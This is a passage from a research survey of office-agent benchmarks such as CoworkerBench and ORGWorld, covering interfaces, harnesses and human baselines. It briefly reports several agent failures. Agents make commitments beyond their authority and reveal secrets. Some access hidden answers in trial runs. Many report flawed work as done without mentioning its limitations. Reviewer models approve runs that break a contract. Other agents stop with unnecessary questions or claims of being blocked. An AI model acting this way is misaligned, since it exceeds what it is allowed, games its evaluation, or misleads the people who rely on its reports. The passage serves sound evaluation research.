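Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked about half of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly all of them but stopped to ask a question, or reported that it was blocked, in 41% of the tasks it carried out. Some of these questions were unnecessary. Others arose when two requests on the same day concerned the same account. The requests were meant as separate tasks, but models read them as conflicting instructions, and a careful employee might well have asked too. The second half of AutoBuddy is still a single-turn test in that nobody answers questions, so an agent that asks usually loses most of the credit.

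The overall score also penalizes false alarms too little. On average, Grok 4.7 wrongly listed 68 finished requests per run as still open. The benchmark carries out only the items that match real tasks, so these mistakes lowered Grok's precision but not its overall score. In an office, the agent might have answered those requests a second time.

### A whole working day

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) combines these demands in 56 simulated companies. In each, the agent works one nine-hour day with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. It has to handle routine duties and new events while coordinating a project across departments, and only colleagues can complete some parts of that project. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every required responsibility and does nothing prohibited.

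Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. With so few days, the two leading scores each have a standard error of six to seven points, so Fable's lead over Gemini is uncertain. The gap between these two and most of the other models is much too large to be due to chance.

All-or-nothing grading of a long day produces low scores even when each part is easy. If a day had 16 independent responsibilities, an agent that handled each one correctly 97.7% of the time, the rate Claude Fable 5 achieved on WorkBench requests, would get about 69% of days entirely right (0.977¹⁶). At 90% reliability, it would get about 19% right. ORGWorld's scores could therefore come from fairly small differences in reliability, and they don't by themselves show that a working day is harder than the sum of its tasks. The whole-day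 score is still the relevant one for an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised all day.

The colleagues in ORGWorld follow scripts. This makes every run comparable, but the colleagues can't respond sensibly to questions the designers didn't foresee.

### How CoworkerBench controls a simulated day

CoworkerBench, published in November 2026, uses language models to simulate colleagues and tries another way to control how the workday unfolds. It has 100 tasks in 60 occupations, with 482 simulated colleagues. The work, such as updating a schedule or answering an email, is technically simple. Most of the difficulty lies in knowing whose decision something is, what the agent may promise, and what it should keep to itself.

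The agent starts without an assigned task. It knows its name and position, and has a folder with the company handbook and notes on current work. All other information is in its inbox or arrives during the day. In one task, the agent is a financial analyst who owes the chief financial officer a board presentation by 4pm. The chief marketing officer wants the analyst to say that the customer acquisition cost on the company dashboard, $1,840 per customer, is wrong, and wants it changed before she writes to the chief executive at 10am. She outranks the analyst but has no authority to assign the work, and she presses the point twice.

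The colleague who knows what the figure includes is in a meeting until 11am. He then explains that the figure is correct but covers a wider range of costs than the marketing chief assumed. An agent that tried to please her by answering "Most likely yes" at 9:45 would fail.

For this test to work, the marketing chief has to apply pressure at the right times and the colleague has to stay out of reach until 11. Barres and colleagues therefore have a program control the timing. Language models decide what the simulated colleagues say and do, but a colleague acts only if the agent has sent or changed something that reaches them, or if the task's script calls for it. A message from one colleague to another doesn't trigger a further reply, so the simulated staff can't start a long conversation that changes the course of the day. The drawback is that colleagues never settle a problem among themselves,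 as they might in a real office.

The simulated clock advances only when the agent acts. Each turn takes 30 simulated seconds, however long the model takes to respond, so a faster model has no advantage. Getting from 9:45 to 11:00 this way would take 150 of the 200 turns a run allows, so an agent that needs the colleague's answer should use the tool that lets it wait. A missed deadline usually means that the agent did things in the wrong order or waited at the wrong time.

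The script contains 95 events and 422 occasions on which a colleague speaks or acts first. In about a third of those 422, the colleague must use fixed words. For everything else, the model playing the colleague chooses the wording. Each colleague also has rules that this model never sees. For example, the marketing chief must not agree before 10:30 to leave the dashboard alone, and another model checks afterwards whether she followed this rule.

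### Which runs count

A simulated colleague who doesn't act as the task requires can make a run meaningless. The agent may pass without facing the pressure the task is meant to test if the marketing chief never sends her second message, or fail through no fault of its own if the colleague's 11am explanation never arrives.

After every run, a program checks that every scripted event that was due took place, that every fixed line went out word for word, and that no colleague's turn is missing. If any check fails, the run is void and gets no score. If a colleague breaks one of the hidden rules, the run isn't void, but the program flags the mistake if the agent acted on it and it affects the grading.

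Faults were uncommon. In a separate experiment of 810 runs, 12 were void, nine because the service that supplied the agent's model had failed, while the other three involved a fault in a colleague. Among the graded runs, 2.9% had a broken rule that could have affected a result, and excluding them changed no agent's success rate by more than 0.6 points.

The tasks contain 566 checks, each covering one thing the agent must or must not do, and a run passes only if it passes every check for its task. Before using a task, Barres and colleagues confirmed that a correct day would pass every check and that deliberately wrong ones would fail. A language model grades the real runs. It agreed with a human reviewer on 93.1% of checks, while two reviewers agreed with each other on 90.4%. On 150 runs where two reviewers fully agreed, the model's verdict differed on eight, and each time it had passed a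 run that the reviewers failed.

### What agents got wrong

GPT-6.2 Astra on its highest reasoning setting did best of the 20 combinations of model and setting, passing 68.2% of single attempts. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% all three times (its pass^3). It solved 32 tasks on some attempts but not others. In half of these, the agent did something the task prohibited in at least one failed run.

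In one such task, Astra acts as the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, so the agent has to update the listings, tell the newsroom and other colleagues, and deal with an advertiser who had planned a gathering around the show. Under the advertiser's contract, only the sales manager can agree a replacement slot. Astra passed all 12 checks in one run. In the other two, it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of these, the advertiser replied as if the slot was available, and Astra's later message that no date was confirmed couldn't undo the offer.

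Across the eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, which they could meet alone with what they had, but only 69.7% of the organizational ones. All 20 combinations did worse on the organizational checks. In 79% of the three strongest combinations' failures on tasks with both kinds of check, the agent had passed every technical check. Agents did worst on organizational checks that call for discretion and fairness, passing 61.3%. A common mistake was revealing a secret while refusing to share it.

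For the nine models tested at two reasoning settings, the higher setting cut failures to take a required action by 30%, but failures to avoid a prohibited one by only 10%. Longer reasoning alone may therefore not eliminate the remaining errors. Newer models have still improved quickly overall. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, passed 20.3% of single attempts, compared with 68.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

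As with AutomationBench and EnterpriseOps-Gym, the scores don't estimate the share of office days an agent could handle, because the tasks were selected partly for difficulty. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept 100 that at least one of four models had failed at least once. The difference between the scores on technical and organizational checks is more informative than the overall scores, because both come from the same runs, although the selection may have favoured tasks with organizational traps.

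The organizational checks seem mostly fair, not just one company's idea of good manners. A separate quality-control team rated them fair in 501 of 562 ratings, and the researchers reworded those it had found unfair. Barres and colleagues also asked five of the models to read 446 finished runs, without the checks, and judge whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. In the television task they approved both of the failed days every time, and Claude Fable 5.2 argued that the director had the right to schedule the slot, which the contract contradicts. The models' approval therefore looks more like a shared blind spot than a reasonable difference of opinion, at least in most cases. Companies that ask one model to review another's work without telling it what to look for may miss similar failures.

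### Whether simulated people distort the scores

A simulated user can forget a detail, reveal it too early or agree too easily, and the agent's score then partly reflects the simulator's behaviour. Li and colleagues found some unsupported or contradictory claims among the simulated users' replies in ThinkingBox. Barres and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026, *Lost in Simulation* and *UserProxyBench*, in which changing only the simulator shifted agents' scores. They also cite evidence that simulated users can be more cooperative than real ones, and that simulated groups can smooth over disagreements. An agent that does well with simulated users may therefore do worse with real customers who answer only part of a question and then stop replying.

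Barres et al. tested their own benchmark by giving three agents the same 30 tasks and changing the model that played the simulated colleagues, which is usually DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent attempted every task three times with each set of colleagues. The last column gives the main experiment's scores on the same tasks with the usual colleagues, so it gives an idea of how much scores vary when the setup is unchanged.

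| Agent | Usual colleagues (DeepSeek) | Kimi K3.1 as colleagues | GPT-6.2 Astra as colleagues | Usual colleagues, main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low reasoning | 51.1% | 55.0% | 46.7% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 | 24.4% | 17.2% | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 28.9% | 14.4% | 25.6% | 16.7% |

None of the changes was statistically significant. The largest was a fall of 14.4 points for the Kimi agent when Kimi also played its colleagues (p = 0.059 after correction for multiple comparisons). But that agent also scored 12.2 points lower in the main experiment, with the usual colleagues, so most of the fall could be chance. Astra came first with all three sets of colleagues.

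However, the test is too small to rule out an effect. The 95% intervals extend 6.5 to 13.6 points either side of each estimate, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of five or even ten points. For comparison, the benchmark's two best models, GPT-6.2 Astra (68.2%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (57.3%), were 10.9 points apart on single attempts. The swap also seems to have changed which tasks the DeepSeek agent passed. Its results on individual tasks correlated at 0.84 between the two sets of runs with the usual colleagues, but at only 0.47 when Kimi took over.

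CoworkerBench's design may still make it less sensitive to the simulated user than a customer-service test is. In a typical conversation with a simulated user, the model playing the user controls when each fact comes out, and a small change in its behavior can determine whether the agent succeeds. In CoworkerBench, the program controls the timing, and much of the information the agent needs is also in files. Running the swap on all 100 tasks would help settle the question, since it should narrow the intervals to roughly four to seven points on either side.

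Even that would only compare language models with each other. If all three are more patient than a real marketing chief, the scores will agree and still be too high. Professionals who worked through the same simulated days generally found them realistic, but complained that the colleagues were terser and more formal than people they knew. To measure how using simulated colleagues affects agents' scores, researchers would need to have people play some of the colleagues, with the same script and checks, and compare the results.

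## Choosing how the agent operates the software

In most of the benchmarks described so far, the agent uses *typed tools*, a fixed list of functions with named and checked inputs. A designer could instead give it a *command line*, where it writes commands or short programs, or a *graphical interface*, where it sees and clicks the same windows and buttons as a person. This choice can change the same model's score on the same tasks by more than 20 points.

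### Moving one meeting in three ways

Suppose it is Thursday, 30 November 2023 in the WorkBench sandbox, and the user writes "Move my next meeting with Nadia to tomorrow at 2pm."

With WorkBench's typed tools, this takes two calls. The agent calls `search_events` for "nadia" from the current time onwards and picks the earliest result, then calls `update_event` with the meeting's ID, the field `event_start` and the value `2023-12-01 14:00:00`. The agent doesn't need to know where the calendar keeps its data, and each call changes one field of one event, so a single mistake does limited damage. But the agent can do only what somebody has written a function for. WorkBench has no tool for sending Nadia an updated invitation, so the agent could tell her only by email.

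Typed tools are slow for bulk work. To push 40 meetings back by a week, the agent needs at least 8 searches, at five results each, and 40 updates. At one call per step, that is at least 48 steps, but the harness in the 2026 rerun stops after 20.

An agent with a command line first has to find out how to access the calendar, for example by reading the calendar service's documentation. It can then write a short program that fetches the events, selects the future ones with Nadia, and changes the earliest. Moving 40 meetings only requires a loop, but a faulty filter could move all 300 events in the calendar at once. If the agent edits the stored data directly, it skips anything the calendar software would normally do after a change, such as notifying the participants.

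With a graphical interface, the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a click, and the harness sends a new screenshot. The agent has to find Nadia's name in the calendar, open the event, change the date and time, and save. Nobody has to write functions, so this works with any software that people can use. But the agent may click the 2:30 row instead of the 2:00 row, or overlook a meeting because the calendar cut off its title.

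| | Typed tools | Command line | Graphical interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meeting | Two calls | One short program, once the agent can reach the calendar | Perhaps a dozen clicks and keystrokes |
| Forty meetings | At least 48 calls | The same program with a loop | Hundreds of actions |
| Typical mistake | Choosing the wrong event | A faulty filter that changes many events | Misreading a name or a time |
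| Out of reach | Anything without a function | Software that offers only a screen | Anything the screen doesn't show |

### A command line against typed tools

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a study at Microsoft, compared interfaces by changing only how the agent could act and keeping the model, task and basic instructions the same. Bash is a widely used command line. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, the simulated software company, and 480 from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

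They also tested mixtures of the two approaches. In *programmatic tool calling*, the agent writes a program that can act only through the typed tools. The table shows the average share of checkpoints or grading criteria that the agent met.

| | Typed tools | Programs over typed tools | Command line | Command line and typed tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% | 67.2% |
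| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 48.5% | 47.2% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 45.5% |

Agents scored 21.8 to 24.5 points higher with a command line than with typed tools on TheAgentCompany, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 completed 50.6% of the tasks in full with a command line and 24.1% with typed tools. Giving the agent typed tools as well as the command line didn't help, and neither did a folder where it could save its own scripts for later tasks.

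Command-line agents also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens than typed-tool agents. For Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, the cost per task fell from $1.20 to $0.37. With typed tools, the full result of each call goes back to the model, which has to process it again at every later step. A command can search a long list and return only the relevant lines. Typed-tool agents also repeated more calls. On TheAgentCompany, 16.2% of their calls were exact copies of an earlier call in the same task, compared with 0.3% for command-line agents.

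Combining several actions in one program doesn't seem to explain most of the command line's advantage. Programs that call typed tools can also combine actions, but they beat ordinary typed tools by only 3.5 points on TheAgentCompany, averaged over the two models, and didn't beat them on APEX-Agents. The comparison is imperfect because these programs often failed, and only 65.2% of the calls on TheAgentCompany succeeded. The rest of the advantage probably comes from what the command line can reach beyond the tool list and from the models' extensive training in using it.

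The size of the gap on TheAgentCompany also depends on the quality of the typed tools. The benchmark doesn't come with any, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 to suit its tasks. Another team's tools might have done better or worse. On APEX-Agents, where they used 20 tools that came with the benchmark, the gap was much smaller, although the work is also different. The command line's advantage was greatest in software engineering and smallest in corporate law. Neither benchmark concentrates on calendars or customer records, so a 20-point gain is unlikely on work like WorkBench's, where Claude Fable 5 has only 2.3 points left to gain.

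In trial runs, some agents accessed answers that were meant to be hidden, and Mak and colleagues closed off these shortcuts before the runs they report.

They recommend a command line where a company can isolate the computer the agent runs on, and programs that call typed tools where security rules limit the agent to approved actions. But an agent that manages customer records needs access to the real records, so a faulty program can damage them even from an isolated computer. The permissions on the agent's account therefore matter as much as the isolation.

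### The screen against ready-made commands

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that use the graphical interface with agents that use commands. It tested them on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, including a word processor, a spreadsheet and Zoom, but also audio and 3D software. Both kinds of agent received the same request and starting state, and the same program checked the result.

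The agents with commands had to use a ready-made set for each application and could not write code that edited the files directly, unlike the agents with an unrestricted command line in the Microsoft study. They were therefore closer to agents with typed tools.

| Model | Screen | Ready-made commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
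| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise the best result on each side, 59.1% through the screen and 48.2% with commands. This comparison understates the screen's advantage because the command result came from GPT-5.5, the newer model. The three models tested both ways scored 24 to 35 points higher through the screen, although the agents' harnesses also differed.

The main problem was missing commands. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the grading programs checked. Missing or faulty commands were the main cause of 93.8% of 80 sampled failures by GPT-5.5. In one task, the agent had to add four chapter labels to a recording. Agents using the screen found the function in the menu, but the commands offered no reliable way to create the labels.

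Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands, using the grading programs to identify what was missing. The agent's score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, above the best result through the screen. This is an upper bound, since a company that writes commands for its own software doesn't know exactly what every future task will require. Even with the repaired commands, the agent passed only 41.7% of spreadsheet tasks, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.4 through the screen.

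Agents that used the screen also failed in other ways. In one task, which required a four-page diagram with labelled shapes and connections, agents using commands created the pages and shapes directly, while agents using the screen ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. Explicit instructions about menus and dialog boxes made GPT-5.4 about 20% faster on a subset of 176 tasks, but its pass rate barely changed, from 59.7% to 60.2%. Its main difficulty was carrying out a long series of actions correctly, even when it knew what they were.

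Newer models have largely overcome this difficulty, at least for common office documents. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026), by the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and acted by clicking and typing. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%.

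The same models scored 2 to 3 points higher with tools for running code than with a browser, at a half to a third of the cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code. Code's main advantage is now its lower cost, and working through the screen remains useful for software that can't be operated any other way.

Most of the remaining losses came from misread screens. Across the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited, reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points, depending on the model, and several models lost nothing to faulty clicks, typing or saving. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations, so in an office someone would have to check the document to find the wrong figure.

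It is fair to call these 52 tasks "solved", but the word is too strong for office work in general. The tasks don't involve calendars, email or customer records, and each comes with a short brief and the necessary files. The 98% is also an average that includes partial credit, not the share of tasks completed.

### The quality of the interface

Interfaces of the same kind can also differ a great deal. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave agents the same tasks, with the same checks, in older and newer releases of six desktop applications. The agents operated each release through its programming functions. With both models, the newest release gave better results than the oldest in every application.

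The largest improvement was in QGIS, a mapping program, where Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33% to 65%. A task counted as a success if the agent solved it at least once in three attempts. In one task, the agent had to colour a map by dividing countries into bands of equal width. In the old release, it had to construct eleven bands by hand and failed after 33 turns. The new release has a function that creates all the bands from a single width, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns.

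Wu and colleagues conclude that agents do better when they can easily find and understand the available functions, when one function does what a user would ask for, and when the agent can read back the result of a change. The tools in office benchmarks sometimes lack these qualities. For example, EmailBench has an out-of-date mailbox, and the original WorkBench limits project-board searches to five cards. Such tools can lower an agent's score, and a company with poor tools could lose work for the same reason.

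### Whether a long list of tools still hurts

In 2024, GPT-4 scored 49% on WorkBench when it had only the relevant tools and 43% when it had all 26. Styles and colleagues concluded that the unnecessary tools hurt its performance.

Even then, the evidence was modest. Claude 2 did slightly better with all the tools, scoring 26% instead of 23%. The effective sample, estimated from GPT-4's results, is about 163 tasks, so a score of 43% has a standard error of nearly four points. The comparison is more precise than that because both conditions used the same tasks, but six points is still not a large gap.

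Unnecessary tools now barely hurt the best models at this scale. In the 2026 rerun by Styles and Miller, every model had all 26 tools. Claude Fable 5 fell 2.3 points short of a perfect score, so unnecessary tools can't have lowered its score by more than that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also coped with extra tools on EnterpriseOps-Gym.

A real company may have hundreds of tools, and the evidence at that scale is less reassuring. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which performance fell by 7% to 85% in tests with between 49 and 741 tools. *GatewayBench* (2026) found fairly stable results with GPT-5.1 as the number of unneeded tools grew from 158 to 358, though in one of its three set-ups the success rate fell from 36.0% to 23.3% in a single run.

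One remedy is to let the agent search for tools instead of listing them all at the start. In internal tests with large tool libraries, Anthropic found that this raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The smaller gain for the newer model suggests that a long tool list harmed it less. Anthropic sells this search feature, so independent tests deserve more weight. In OfficePrism, where each task comes with 135 to 198 functions, Liu and colleagues tested search on 50 pairs of model and harness. They found a median gain of only 1.1 points, and the agents needed more steps in all 50 pairs.

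Tools that resemble the right one may do more harm than many unrelated tools. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) deliberately includes similar tools in its test, for example `create_event` when the agent should update an existing event. If the agent used `create_event` to move Nadia's meeting, a new event would appear on Friday and the old one would still be there. WorkBench's 2024 experiment couldn't measure this effect because its "relevant tools" for a calendar task included all the calendar tools, so `create_event` was available in both conditions.

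### A score belongs to a combination

The harness affects the score even when the tools are the same. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 396 tasks involving simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each model attempted every task three times in a simple loop and three times in each of four harnesses that people use with their own agents.

On average, the four harnesses scored only 0.05 points lower than the simple loop. Scores for individual models changed much more. On tasks where the agent had to ask the user for missing information, the OpenHands harness raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7. Both differences had the same direction in all three runs. But the study includes 192 comparisons of this kind, so the largest differences are probably partly due to chance.

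A harness can change an agent's behaviour. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol needed information that only the user had. It asked the user when run in the simple loop, but in OpenClaw, a harness that encourages searching, it made more than 150 tool calls looking for the information in the connected services.

OfficePrism also found that scores depend on the harness. With the same model and the same way of presenting the tools, the best and worst of five harnesses typically differed by 8.6 points, and one model's score ranged from 53.6% to 69.0%. Each result comes from a single run of 420 tasks, but chance doesn't explain the whole gap, because the best and worst of five runs of an identical system would differ by at most about five points on average.

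Changing the harness affects models' scores more than their ranking. When Yang and colleagues compared each pair of models in the simple loop and in each of the other harnesses, the same model scored higher in both harnesses in 251 of 264 comparisons. A published ranking can therefore be a reasonable guide to which model to try first, even if the company uses another harness, but the score is a much weaker guide to how often the agent will succeed there.

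A report should therefore describe the whole combination. For Claude Fable 5's result on WorkBench, this would look as follows.

| What to state | Claude Fable 5 on WorkBench |
|---|---|
| Score | 97.7% of 690 tasks completed, 1.9% with side effects |
| Harness | A simple loop with at most 20 steps |
| Interface | Typed tools, called through the model provider's own format |
| Tools offered | All 26, with most searches limited to five results |
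| Version of the benchmark | The corrected version from 2026 |
| Attempts | One per task |
| Cost | At most about $0.36 per task |

It should also give the model's reasoning setting, since this can change the score and the cost. For an agent with a command line, readers need to know which files, networks and accounts it could reach, because that access determines what it could do and what it could damage.

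The 98% applies only to an agent with 26 clean functions that Styles and colleagues wrote for the test. A company whose customer database has no such functions would have to write them, or have the agent work through the screen as its employees do. WorkBench hasn't tested either setup, so the company should run its own trial with the harness and interface it intends to use.

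## Setting up a human baseline

Claude Fable 5's 97.7% on WorkBench would be remarkable if office workers got 85% of the same tasks right, and much less so if they got 99%. The WorkBench paper includes no human score. Styles and colleagues thought a human baseline would help show how much it mattered that some of their long single-message requests may be unrealistic, but that it would be hard to carry out.

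### Why a human score also measures the interface

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent does WorkBench tasks by calling functions.
2. People would do the same tasks through a graphical interface.
3. How well people do depends partly on the quality of that interface.
4. A human score would therefore measure the interface as well as the tasks.

A person with a search box can find the next meeting with Nadia in a few seconds. Without one, they have to page through the calendar week by week and may miss her name. WorkBench has no user interface, so someone would have to build one to test people on it, and the human score would depend on how good that interface was.

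The argument is sound, but an agent's score depends on the quality of its functions in the same way, and agents are still worth testing. Because of this dependence, a comparison between the two scores needs careful interpretation.

A two-by-two table makes the problem clearer. The times are invented, and the task is to cancel five future meetings with Sam.

| | Graphical interface | Functions |
|---|---|---|
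| Person | 120 seconds | Unknown |
| Agent | 300 seconds | 30 seconds |

A researcher can measure three of these times, but the fourth is impractical because a person would have to type the name and inputs of `search_events`, read the results as rows of text, and copy an eight-digit ID into `delete_event` five times. Few office workers do anything like this, and their times would mostly reflect typing speed. A form with a box for each input would help, but that would be a graphical interface.

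Without the missing time measurement, nobody can say how much the graphical interface slows people down or speeds them up. Researchers have to assume an effect, and the answer depends heavily on that assumption.

| Assumption | Implied time for a person using functions |
|---|---|
| The graphical interface adds the same 270 seconds for people as for agents | −150 seconds |
| It makes both take ten times as long | 12 seconds |
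| People need twice as long to type function calls as to use the screen | 240 seconds |

The first result is impossible, and the second would require a person to type at least six function calls in 12 seconds. The third is plausible only because someone chose a plausible number instead of measuring one.

The three measured times still allow two useful comparisons. On the same screen, the person is two and a half times as fast as the agent. When each works in the usual way, the agent is four times as fast as the person. An employer deciding how to get the meetings cancelled needs the second comparison. It should reflect the quality of the human interface, because employees work with that interface every day. The study should test people on the calendar they really use, since a crude one built for the study would make them look slower than they are.

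### What different baselines measure

| What people do | What the result measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same screens as the agent | Skill at operating that software | Agents may do better with functions or code |
| Use screens built over the same data | People's performance with those screens | The screens are new to them |
| Use their usual software | Work as people really do it | The researcher can't easily reset or compare the starting data |
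| Work with an AI assistant | The person and the assistant together | The result depends on the assistant |
| Check that each task can be solved | Whether the tasks and the grader are sound | There is no typical human score |

The last option is the cheapest, and every benchmark should include it before testing any agent. Having one expert attempt each task is enough to find requests that break the company's rules or need a missing tool. This is less necessary for WorkBench now, because an agent has completed 98% of its tasks, which shows that those tasks can be solved.

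### The same screens for both

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh et al., 2026) compared people and agents on computer and phone tasks. The agents saw screenshots and clicked, typed and tapped, so they used the same interface as the people. The human participants had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks before.

| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
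| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |

The average, which also includes 12 tasks that combine a desktop with a phone, was 77.3% for people and 68.5% for Opus 5.5, the best agent. People did about as well on the iPhone as on Linux, so the agents' trouble with iPhones comes mostly from their own limitations, not from harder tasks or screens.

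People also failed almost a quarter of these tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's 89.6% on Linux does not show that it does worse than people.

Designers can't use human difficulty to predict which tasks agents will fail. Shen and colleagues write that people cope well with small changes in an interface, unexpected dialog boxes and edits that still need saving, but can be slower at repetitive data entry. Agents are efficient when the screen is simple and the request spells out the result, and they have more trouble with crowded screens and long tasks. One of the email tasks asks for three emails with deliberately similar subjects and openings, in a fixed order, with every blank line preserved. A person could easily paste the wrong text into the second email, but copying text exactly is easy for a language model.

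People needed an average of 68 steps and 3.3 minutes for an OS-Omni task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests how well agents operate professional desktop software. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which ran an agent on all 108 of its tasks, gives a median human time of about 1.6 hours, nearly 30 times the OS-Omni average. Human times show how long a job takes, but not how often people got it right.

The same study shows how easily a comparison can move from one column of the two-by-two table to the other. Its agent could run commands as well as use the screen, while most of the benchmark's official results come from agents limited to the screen. If an agent that can do both finishes sooner than a person, part of its advantage may come from the command line.

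### People in their usual software

Researchers can also let people work as they normally would. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired three freelancers for each of 16 tasks, such as analysing data, writing a report or designing a logo. The freelancers chose their own software, and a program recorded their screens, clicks and keystrokes. Four AI agents attempted the same tasks.

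People and agents shared 83% of their high-level steps, almost always in the same order. But people carried out those steps in programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote code 93.8% of the time, even for slides and logos, although they could also click and type. To measure an agent's skill with a graphical interface, a researcher therefore has to stop it from writing code.

People took 981 actions per task on average and agents 34, but comparing these counts is meaningless because one human action might be typing a short phrase, while one agent action might be writing an entire file. Times are easier to compare. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. They also succeeded less often, by 32.5 to 49.5 percentage points, but these were 2025 agents, and current ones would do much better.

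The freelancers used an AI tool in 24.5% of the human runs, because nobody had told them not to. Those who used AI for a single step were 24.3% faster than those who worked without it, and those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and correct the output. The freelancers chose how to use AI, so differences in experience may explain part of both figures. A study that lets people use their usual software measures AI-assisted work as well as unaided work.

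Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, had 20 people complete 100 office tasks, such as producing reports, spreadsheets and presentations, without AI help. They had first interviewed the participants and tested them on sample tasks. At least two people did each task, and the tasks took 2.32 hours on average. The best human submission for each task averaged 27.8 points out of 100, compared with 17.9 for the best of five models. None of the five came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and stronger models would probably narrow or close the gap.

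The human score helps readers interpret both the grading and the models' scores. A file that fails any check for whether it is usable gets zero, and on 29% of the tasks even the best human submission got zero. Either people often hand in unusable work or the checks are very strict. The model's 17.9 is nearly two thirds of the human score, but a reader who saw it alone would think the model had failed almost completely.

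### The best attempt or the average one

Taking the best submission also raises the human score, much as an agent's pass@k is higher than its pass@1. Zhou and colleagues reasonably describe their baseline as the level of the best junior worker, but an employer who assigns a task usually gets one attempt from one person.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which reports every attempt, shows the effect clearly. It tested whether AI systems can build agents for businesses, such as one that answers managers' questions from a CRM. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They could question the same simulated business user as the AI system, and the same program and judges scored what they built. They could also use Claude Code, a coding assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8. The table compares their results with the average of three successful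 attempts by Opus 4.8 working alone.

| Agent to build | Two people | Average of the two | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarise customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Review documents for compliance | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Make slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Serve airline customers | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answer questions from a CRM | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
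| Serve bank customers | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Two people did each of the seven tasks. The better of the two beat the model on six tasks, but their average score was higher than the model's on only four. Averaged over all the tasks, people scored 0.58 and the model 0.54. Two people on the same task differed by 0.17 on average, about four times the gap between people and the model, so different people could easily have reversed the result.

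Since the people had the same model to help them, this experiment mostly measures what a person adds to Opus 4.8. People seem to help partly by asking better questions. They obtained 83% of the simulated business user's requirements, compared with 65% for the best AI system, which used the newer Claude Opus 5. However, the harnesses also differed, and Opus 5 scored 59% in Claude Code but at most 56% in the researchers' own harness.

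### Professionals in the agent's seat

Barres and colleagues ran the most detailed human study of office work as part of CoworkerBench, whose agents spend a simulated day among colleagues played by a language model. They built a set of screens, called a desk, with email, chat, a calendar and files. People using the desk had the same tasks, documents, deadlines and colleagues as the agents, and the same model graded what they did.

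The 54 participants were US professionals in business and financial operations with a bachelor's degree and 5 to 10 years of experience. No more than three came from any one occupation. Each received $100 per workday, however long it took, plus up to $50 for the checks they met. They first did two practice days and received general feedback, for example on how well they had kept people informed, but nobody told them what the checks were.

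The clock on the desk ran eight times faster than real time, so a working day lasted up to an hour. The baseline includes 254 workdays on 36 tasks, split between two experiments. In the first, 21 people did the same eight tasks in random order, half of them with an AI assistant. In the second, another 33 people always had the assistant and did three tasks each from a set of 28.

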